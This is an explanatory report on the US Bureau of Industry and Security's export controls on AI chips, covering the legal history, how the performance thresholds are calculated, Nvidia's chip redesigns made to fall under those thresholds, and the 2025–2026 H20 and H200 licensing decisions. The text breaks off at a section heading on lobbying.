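# The Bureau of Industry and Security and US Governance of AI Computing Power

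## What the Bureau of Industry and Security is and how an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, or the bureau) is the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that determine who may ship what to whom, and investigates people who ship without permission. Its older controls cover items such as encryption software, chemical precursors and jet-engine technology. Since October 2022 it has also controlled exports of the chips that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), so it is now responsible for much of US policy on AI computing power ("compute" for short).

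Congress never gave the bureau a mandate over AI as such, and its authority over AI grew in steps. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and national capability, traces those steps from chips to model weights to named models. The first controls covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and later ones covered other countries from which those goods might reach China. In January 2025 the bureau issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The government dropped the rule, but the law behind it stayed in place. In June 2026 a letter required the AI company Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive its Mythos and Fable models.

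The bureau has a role in governing AI largely because of legal powers that predate AI. Presidents already had broad standing power over exports, and the bureau exercised it. The government could therefore control chip exports by issuing a new rule, whereas a general power to supervise AI development inside the United States would have required a new statute.

### From wartime controls to a permanent statute

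The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the federal government has limited exports through quotas and bans. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) dates the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. Congress extended that power to civilian goods in 1942. After the war it kept the power because foreign demand for scarce American goods was pushing up prices at home. The Soviet Union became the main concern only with the Export Control Act of 1949. That act gave three grounds for a control: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy, and guarding national security. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still sort their controls in much the same way.

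The 1949 act worked almost as an embargo. By the late 1960s, some members of Congress and industry experts argued that it was causing American companies to lose sales to European and Japanese competitors, and Congress loosened the system with new acts in 1969 and 1979. Since 1969, officials have had to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether the buyer could get a comparable product elsewhere in sufficient quantity. If so, the American seller loses a sale and the control doesn't keep the buyer from getting the technology.

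Two changes in the 1990s matter for the chip rules. The George H. W. Bush administration shifted the focus of export policy toward weapons of mass destruction and made more use of "catch-all" controls, which can restrict even ordinary items depending on who is buying them and for what purpose. In 1994, the Western allies dissolved COCOM, the committee through which they had coordinated their Cold War embargoes. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not let members block one another's sales, so an administration that wants stricter controls than its allies do must persuade them or act alone.

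The bureau dates from the 1980s. In 1985 the Reagan administration took export licensing and enforcement away from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration so that the same office would no longer both promote exports and police them. The Bureau of Export Administration formally opened in October 1987, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Bureau of Industry and Security in April 2002. Kenneth Juster, then its head, explained that its work lay "where industry and national security intersect" and included protecting critical infrastructure as well as licensing.

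The 1979 act repeatedly expired, and presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring national emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the whole system ran on emergency powers from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the controls a permanent statutory basis, which the bureau relied on when it turned to AI chips four years later.

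### A duty to count the cost

GAO, Congress's auditor, describes the bureau's task in *Export Controls* (2025) as protecting national security while still facilitating trade. ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), permits controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. It treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as a security interest in its own right, and as dependent on American firms being competitive in global markets. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect both that leadership and that competitiveness. An official who wants to stop a chip sale to China therefore has to consider how the lost revenue would affect the American chipmaker.

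In its everyday work, the bureau must weigh the harm a control does to industry. This duty is narrower than trade promotion, which people often call half of the bureau's mission, alongside security. The International Trade Administration is responsible for finding customers for American goods abroad, and the 2002 announcement confirmed that the bureau's new name didn't change that, though it also listed "defense trade advocacy" among the bureau's own tasks. The Commerce Department's *DOO 10-16* (2022), the order that sets out the powers of the bureau's head, does open with the department's 1903 charge to "foster, promote, and develop" commerce.

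The bureau's leaders have described the balance differently over time. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Jeffrey Kessler (2026) defined the mission as safeguarding "the crown jewels of the American economy", by which he meant critical technology and supply chains. On that view, the bureau protects industry as well as restraining it.

ECRA also lists the dangers that justify a control, including the spread of weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. It adds aims such as protecting human rights. It does not list accidents with AI systems that American companies build and run in the United States.

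### Offices and officials

An under secretary of commerce, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, runs the bureau. The secretary of commerce has delegated to this official nearly all the department's powers under ECRA, along with several that have little to do with exports. These include powers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for managing industry in the interest of national defense, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Under Section 232, the bureau investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president may then impose tariffs. Kessler reported such tariffs on semiconductors, among other goods, so the same official is responsible for both licensing chip exports and investigating chip imports.

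Two assistant secretaries divide the export work, one heading Export Administration and the other Export Enforcement. Export Administration writes the rules and decides license applications. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices* page, Export Administration includes an Office of Technology Evaluation, which studies whether controls are working and whether foreign substitutes exist. Export Enforcement's special agents can make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas and seize goods leaving the country, and its analysts use intelligence to vet license applications. The bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024.

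The remaining unit, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, deals with technology from foreign adversaries that enters American supply chains. In mid-2026 it was working mainly on a rule that bars these adversaries' software from US passenger vehicles starting with model year 2027. Despite its name, the office has little to do with AI chip exports.

The bureau shares decisions about export controls with other agencies. ECRA directs Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy when drawing up its lists, and all three may review any license application and recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go through a series of interagency committees and can reach the president. Rules issued under the bureau's legal authority also sometimes originate elsewhere in the government. When the bureau published new chip controls in November 2026, its *BIS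 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) described them as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which is one of the three regular reviewers.

### One shipment of AI chips

Suppose an American company wants to sell several thousand advanced AI chips, mounted in servers, to a data center operator in Malaysia in late November 2026.

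The first step in applying an export control is to establish that US law covers the goods. Anything located in the United States or of US origin is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Many AI chips, however, are made in Taiwan and may be shipped to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes most of that gap by extending US control to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some of these, so the rule reaches very far.

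The next step is classification. Every item on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Whether a chip belongs there depends on its total processing performance, which measures speed, and its performance density, which measures speed per unit of chip area. Exporters ordinarily classify their own products. For some advanced chips, however, the rules presume that the chip belongs in the controlled category, and a factory handling a design from a company without approved status has to overcome that presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, notes that the bureau has just narrowed the ways to do so.

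The company then looks up the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the November rule requires a license to send advanced computing items to three of them. One is D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up in China, so the Malaysian sale needs a license. If the servers were going to a qualifying end user headquartered in the United States, an exclusion would apply and the seller would only have to report the transaction.

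An export can require a license because of who the buyer is, as well as where the item is going. The bureau maintains the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exports need a license that it usually refuses. An interagency committee identifies the parties to list. A shipment that would otherwise need no license can require one if the buyer is listed, even if the item is too ordinary to have its own entry on the control list.

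An end-use control is a license requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. Older end-use controls cover uses such as missiles and chemical weapons. The November rule created one for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. It targets remote access, in which, for example, a customer in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia over a network and the chips never enter China. The American seller therefore has to know who its customer's customers are, which is much harder than checking a name against a list.

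If any of these tests requires a license, the company applies to the bureau. ECRA forbids the bureau from charging a fee for the application. The other departments can review the application, and the bureau may approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions on the license.

Permission to export does not settle what happens afterward. If the Malaysian operator sends the servers on to another country, that is a reexport. If it sells them to a neighbor, or puts them to a different use without moving them at all, that is an in-country transfer. Either can need a license of its own. A transfer inside the United States can count too: when an engineer at the chip company shows controlled design technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as a deemed export to the colleague's country. (Permanent residents are exempt.)

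The bureau can also require licenses for exports outside its published lists. ECRA lets it tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a license. Exporters call this notice an is-informed letter, and it binds the company that receives it without any public rule.

The process is weakest after delivery. A license file records what the buyer and seller declared, but someone still has to check whether those declarations stay true. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the controls depend on reliable ways of checking compliance. They sort the available methods by whether each verifies a chip's location, user or use. The exporter answered the same questions at the start, but they are harder to answer once the servers are running in someone else's building.

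### Why govern AI through chips at all

The law allowed the bureau to control AI chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest case for why chips were the right thing to control. It credits a 2018 paper by T. Hwang as among the first to recognize this. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from a buyer, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms and finished models because they are easy to copy and share. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. Training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its time, is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that draws a great deal of power. And a government has few companies to regulate, because only a few firms can design the chips, make them or build the most advanced lithography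 machines that the factories need. The paper argues that these properties make possible what it calls compute governance, which means using control over computing power to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules against reckless development.

The paper acknowledges that small specialized models can be dangerous without much compute, that monitoring threatens privacy and trade secrets, and that control over chips concentrates power in whoever holds it. Later writers' main objection is that algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the slowest of these rates, and fewer than 200 in one year at the fastest. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers now also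 improve capability by using more compute when a model answers questions, which rules based on training compute don't cover. It concludes that training compute thresholds still work as a first screen but are not enough to support a whole regime.

Both points are strong objections to a fixed threshold, such as a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They are weaker objections to limits on bulk chip sales to a rival country, because those limits aim for a relative advantage. At any given level of efficiency, a country with fewer chips can train fewer models and run fewer copies of them. The total stock of chips also matters more when models use more compute to answer questions.

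Export control, however, is only one way to govern compute. It influences who gets compute by controlling what crosses the border. Sastry and colleagues also discuss required reports on large training runs, an international registry of chips, and arrangements under which several parties must consent before a risky run goes ahead. Most of these would apply to American developers in American data centers, where no chip is leaving the country and so there is no export to license.

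## How the bureau learned to write rules about AI chips

Until October 2022, the bureau tried to keep American computing hardware out of Chinese weapons programs largely by adding the organizations behind them to its Entity List. In 2015 it listed China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centers. The university had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, which US officials believed were being used in nuclear explosives work. The bureau listed five more organizations in 2019 and another seven, including the chip designer Phytium, in 2021.

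A list of restricted buyers only helps if sellers can tell who is really buying. In its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was removing the barriers between its civilian and military research, so exporters could no longer easily tell which purchases would end up in a weapons program. The rule kept the list but also required a license to sell a sufficiently powerful chip to anyone in China, whether a missile institute or an internet company.

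The new aim came from the White House. In September 2022, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The older policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. A fixed threshold suits the newer aim because the gap widens every year as chips sold elsewhere get faster, without further action by the bureau.

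The first restrictions, made public on September 1, 2022, stopped the chip designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. This partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, until the bureau issued the full rule on October 7.

### The October 2022 rule

The core of the rule was a new entry on the control list, 3A090, for chips that met two conditions. First, the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to total at least 600 gigabytes per second across all its connections in both directions, excluding traffic to working memory. Second, the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800.

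The bureau multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because a chip can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip gets different scores for different number formats, the bureau uses the highest.

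Nvidia's A100, a widely used chip for training AI models at the time, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent above the threshold. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the bandwidth limit. The bureau did not explain in the rule's preamble how it chose either number, but the drafters very likely consulted the A100's datasheet.

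Bandwidth matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. A fast chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting for data. The bandwidth condition therefore covered chips suited to large clusters and excluded many gaming graphics cards, which do a lot of arithmetic but have less need to exchange data with other chips. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers that contain the controlled chips, so a buyer couldn't avoid the license requirement by ordering a finished server. The bureau would review most applications for these items with a presumption of denial.

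A buyer could still assemble a powerful machine from chips below the threshold, so the rule included an end-use control on supercomputers. It required a license for certain chips and computers if the exporter knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and the volume equals a room about 35 feet on each side.) The control also covered equipment used to install or repair such a machine. One company or trade group later objected that a Chinese customer could start below the limit and quietly add hardware from other suppliers, so the exporter could not rely on a statement signed at the time of sale.

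To reach goods made abroad, the bureau wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and expanded an existing one. For a chip made in Taiwan, the exporter works through a series of questions:

- Does the chip, or the computer that contains it, meet the performance limits?
- Is it the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is?
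- Does the seller know that it is going to China, or into something else that is?

If the answer to all of these is yes, US law applies. The supercomputer version depends on what the item will be used for. The expanded rule applied to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including Phytium, the facial recognition company SenseTime and several supercomputing centers. It brought a wider range of foreign-made goods under US control when one of these organizations was involved in the sale.

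These measures would have achieved less if Chinese factories could make the same chips, so the rule also added an entry for advanced chipmaking equipment, 3B090, and a broader control on the factories. If an exporter knew that a Chinese plant was making advanced chips, even an ordinary item destined for that production needed a license. For processors, "advanced" meant a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometers or better, or one with three-dimensional transistors. For memory, it meant a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the features are packed) of 18 nanometers or less for DRAM, and 128 or more layers for NAND flash. For some items, the exporter also needed a license if it could not find out what the plant could make. Separate provisions limited how Americans could help such plants.

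The bureau estimated that the chip entries would generate 1,600 additional license applications a year, compared with 50 for the new equipment entry and five for supercomputers.

The bureau put the whole rule into force before asking the public for comments, as ECRA allows. It later explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment. As a result, many of the rule's mistakes became apparent only after companies had to obey it.

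### Why the bureau rewrote the chip test in 2023

The 2022 entry covered only chips that met thresholds for both arithmetic performance and link bandwidth, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of them. Nvidia slowed the links on its A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market, but kept their arithmetic fast. In the October 2023 rule, the bureau concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, and it dropped the bandwidth condition. A chip that reached the performance threshold of 4,800 now needed a license however slow its links were. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the bureau based the change on public comments, recent technology and its analysis of the first rule's effects.

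The bureau also replaced the arithmetic score with a more exact version, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A "multiply-accumulate", the basic step in the matrix arithmetic of AI models, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the number of these steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. The A100 performs about 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as before.

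The 2022 rule left some chips' scores open to argument. Companies had complained that it never defined an "operation", and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The rule also set the bit length by the longest input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results into a 32-bit total, so a literal reader could have used 32 and doubled the score. The 2023 formula bases the bit length only on the numbers being multiplied. Like the 2022 formula, it ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

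With the bandwidth condition gone, a buyer could still get around the 4,800 line by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau's remedy was a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimeters. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors, count toward the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon. The A100's die measures about 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 6.04.

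The 2023 rule combined the two measures in two tiers, 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Data center chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice, after which the government may require a license |
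| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice, after which the government may require a license |

If a designer divided an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density as the original, so all three would still fall in the upper tier. Dividing it into four would lower each chip's TPP to 1,248, below the floor of 1,600, and remove the license requirement. But the buyer would then have to install and connect four times as many chips to get the same total performance.

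The lower tier also makes it expensive to avoid the controls by enlarging the die. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimeters of modern silicon, nearly twice the area of the A100, to bring its density below 1.6. Just under 2,400, however, the density limit rises to 3.2, which a die of about 750 square millimeters can meet. A chip the size of an A100 with slightly less than half its TPP therefore fell outside both tiers, and Nvidia later designed its H20 to stay within those limits.

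For chips in the lower tier, the bureau created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a license. The entry does not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. If their TPP is higher, as with a few top gaming cards, the exporter can use the same procedure. This let the bureau strictly control data center chips without requiring a license for ordinary consumer graphics cards.

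The revision also applied the controls to more countries, after the bureau had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. The bureau extended the license requirement from China and Macau to countries in three of its country groups, with exceptions for close partners, and generally presumed approval for destinations outside the arms-embargo group. The upper-tier chips needed a license anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The bureau added "red flags", or warning signs, for chip factories to check when a customer sent them a design that might belong in 3A090.

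### From processors to memory

The 2022 rule excluded traffic to memory from its bandwidth calculation. But memory is one of the main limits on an AI chip's performance, because the chip often has to wait for data from the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. In December 2024 the bureau began controlling these stacks as a separate item, under a new paragraph of the same entry, 3A090.c.

TPP can't be used to set a limit for memory, which doesn't do the arithmetic that TPP measures. The bureau instead adapted the idea of density, dividing the memory's bandwidth by its area and setting the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The control also applied earlier in the supply chain, since a Chinese company that designed its own AI processor and found a factory to make it would still need memory that could supply it with data quickly enough.

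The bureau still uses total processing performance (TPP), its formula for deciding whether a single chip can be exported, and now applies it to whole data centers. Its November 2026 rule on remote access sets the limit for a data center serving Chinese companies at 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster, or about 2,400 A100s. High-bandwidth memory has no TPP, so the limit does not cover it.

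### Who knew about chips

Before the bureau wrote rules for AI chips, its control list already had a measure for whole computers, "adjusted peak performance", which adds up computing power across many processors. Exporters had long used it to classify their machines. Aaron Amundson, director of the bureau's Information Technology Controls Division, was the contact for technical questions about the 2023 rule. The division's specialists knew the rest of the list well enough to answer difficult questions about where a product belonged. For example, when a company asked about network routers with chips above the new threshold, the bureau replied that it would treat them as telecommunications equipment, outside the new computer controls.

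The bureau got much of its detailed knowledge of chips from industry. It consulted its technical advisory committees, which are drawn largely from the companies it regulates, before the October 2022 rule, and afterward "engaged extensively" with them on the parameters of 3A090. It credited one of them, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, with close involvement in defining TPP, the formula used to decide which of the industry's products need a license. The committee had considered writing a manual to explain the old calculation, then decided that a simpler calculation would be better.

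The bureau also learned from public comments. It received 43 responses to the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. Several led directly to corrections. Companies had struggled with a catch-all provision for products that were listed elsewhere but matched the new chips' performance, so the bureau replaced it with specific paragraphs in nine existing entries. Another commenter pointed out that the rule had added a national security control to some computer technology, which therefore required a license for every country except Canada. The bureau agreed that it hadn't intended this. A third commenter warned that Chinese users could rent computing power abroad. The bureau shared the concern and asked for further comments, but it did not introduce a control on remote access until November 2026.

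The bureau also needed to know what Chinese companies could make for themselves. It had aimed the 2022 controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not produce, yet in 2023 it asked the public for specific information about Chinese capabilities. It credited intelligence agencies and press reports with helping it find weaknesses in its first rule.

The Defense, Energy and State Departments had a formal role in choosing targets because they sit with Commerce on the committee that votes on the Entity List. That committee approved the changes for the 28 Chinese organizations. Energy runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and their supercomputers, so it was probably a good source on which machines matter for weapons design. Neither rule attributes the chip formulas to these departments.

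White House staff set the goal, and at least some of them knew the technology in detail. Tarun Chhabra, who led technology policy on the National Security Council staff, argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* for extending controls from chipmaking machines to their components and servicing. He had come to the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had published studies of chip export controls, so some outside research probably reached the government through the people it hired. The paper by Sastry and colleagues on compute governance appeared in 2024, too late to have inspired either rule.

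Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau from 2022 to January 2025 after a long career at the Defense Department, explained the controls in military terms. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, the former under secretary said that AI would drive future military operations, which was also the White House's argument. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) says the bureau "dutifully complied" with the China hawks in Washington by adding one rule after another. This fairly describes where the policy came from, but it leaves out the work of turning a demand for a larger lead into a test that an exporter can apply to a product.

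That work stretched the bureau. One commenter who had dealt with its staff soon after the 2022 rule came out said they did not seem ready to advise the public on it. The bureau pointed to its published guidance and to internal training for the staff who handled most inquiries. The 2023 document still contradicted itself. In one reply, the bureau told a commenter that it was keeping the bandwidth condition, but the entry it adopted no longer had one. In April 2024, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected "inadvertent errors" in the October 2023 rules.

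This evidence suggests that the bureau's own expertise was mostly in export control. It knew how to define a product, extend US law to a foreign factory and close a gap between two entries. It got much of its knowledge of chips and Chinese industry from others, but became better at using that knowledge as it saw how companies responded. By 2024 it could apply the idea behind one formula to a different kind of component. Its new knowledge was still about hardware. An official can calculate a chip's TPP and density from its specifications and dimensions without knowing anything about the models that will run on it.

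## Chipmakers' redesigns, lobbying and knowledge of the product

Once the bureau publishes a threshold, a chip designer can calculate, before building a chip, how fast it can be and still be sold to China without a license. Nvidia designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 this way, reducing only the aspects of performance that the rules measured at the time. All three chips were legal when Nvidia introduced them because they fell below the limits then in force.

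### Designing to the threshold

Nvidia learned the outline of the first threshold before the public did. In late August 2022, the government told the company by letter that it would need licenses to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China. The requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, so a chip that matched it in only one of these could still be exported there without a license.

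The A800 became public in early November 2022, a month after the October rule. Nvidia said the chip had gone into production in the third quarter, so work on it probably began with the letter. Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic score but cut its twelve links, of 50 gigabytes per second each, to eight, for a total of 400 gigabytes per second. The connection to the host server adds another 64, bringing the total to 464, well under the rule's limit of 600.

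The H800, which followed in March 2023, showed the weakness of the 2022 test more clearly. It was a version of the H100, which performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The H800 needed no license because Nvidia had cut the speed of its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

Good engineers could work around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote their own communication code and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of chips from Nvidia, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The other $4 billion worth was due in 2024, by which time the A800 and H800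 needed export licenses.

The bureau announced its new test on October 17, 2023, eleven months after the A800 appeared and seven months after the H800. About three weeks later, reports described the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. It uses the same die as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

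The H20 therefore fell just outside both parts of the 2023 rule's lower tier. Its TPP was 1.3 percent below one part's threshold of 2,400, and its density was 9 percent below the other's threshold of 3.2. The large die lowered its density, because the formula includes the area of circuits the designer has switched off.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
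|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

Because the 2023 rule had dropped the bandwidth condition, Nvidia could give the H20 the full-speed links it had removed from the H800. It also gave the H20 memory about 19 percent faster than the H100's. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But running a trained model requires reading its weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer questions. The bureau's December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory did not restrict the H20, since it applied to memory sold separately and not to memory already packaged with a processor.

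In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a control threshold to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 needed no license for another 16 months. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong, which includes sales of products other than AI chips, rose from $10.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2024 to $17.1 billion in the next.

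### The H20 in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The bureau imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter instead of changing the published thresholds. The law firm HSF Kramer says the bureau is using such letters more and more. The requirement also covered any chip that equaled the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 formula ignored both measures. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

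Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and the actual charge was $4.5 billion. In the quarter that ended in April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. AMD, whose MI308 chip came under the same requirement, expected to lose up to $800 million.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then campaigned against the export controls in public and in private. In May he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. He met President Trump at the White House in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20.

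Lobbying is one possible cause of the decision, and trade talks are another. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to negotiations in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The argument about dependence came from Nvidia, so the company had at least given the administration a reason for a concession that the administration may have wanted to make anyway.

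The licenses came in August. Trump said that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of the revenue from the chips in return and had settled for 15, and AMD accepted the same terms. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it. It is doubtful that the government can lawfully collect such a payment, because the Constitution bans export taxes.

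Very little money was at stake by then, because Beijing had begun discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much faster H200 for a 25 percent share.

### What the company knows and what the bureau has to ask

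Nvidia knows years ahead what its next chips will do, how many it can get made and who has ordered them. The bureau learns about these things mainly through license applications, public comments and its industry advisory committees. Applications are the most useful of these sources because they list the buyer, quantity and use, but chips below the threshold don't require one. Nvidia's redesigns therefore kept its chips out of the bureau's license records as well as its control. While the H20 needed no license, for example, the bureau received no applications for the chip's sales to China.

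Once a license requirement applies, the bureau can see the demand, but outsiders usually can't because ECRA keeps applications confidential unless officials or certain members of Congress decide to release them. In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released totals showing that Nvidia and AMD had sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). An approval permits a shipment but doesn't prove that a sale took place.

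The bureau has also turned to Nvidia for help with the terms of its licenses. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes one such exchange. Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, sent Teter a draft of the security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter passed it to Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, who suggested edits. He combined their views into one position and, at Kessler's request, joined a call among US agencies to present it.

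This account is a summary by the committee's majority and includes neither the transcript nor Kessler's side. But the majority belongs to the president's party, so it had little partisan reason to embarrass his officials. There is also an innocent reason to ask buyers about draft conditions, since a condition that no customer can meet amounts to a ban. In an ordinary rulemaking, the bureau would publish the draft, and rival companies, researchers and allied governments could comment. According to the committee, the customers' views instead reached the agencies through the company that stood to profit from the sale.

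Nvidia knows its products well but knows much less about where they go. It sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies. Teter told the committee that Nvidia had blocked sales to certain customers but might not have told the computer makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. Officials who rely on Nvidia for the location of its chips are therefore often relying on companies further down the supply chain, which have their own reasons to complete a sale.

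### Lobbying in figures and in meetings

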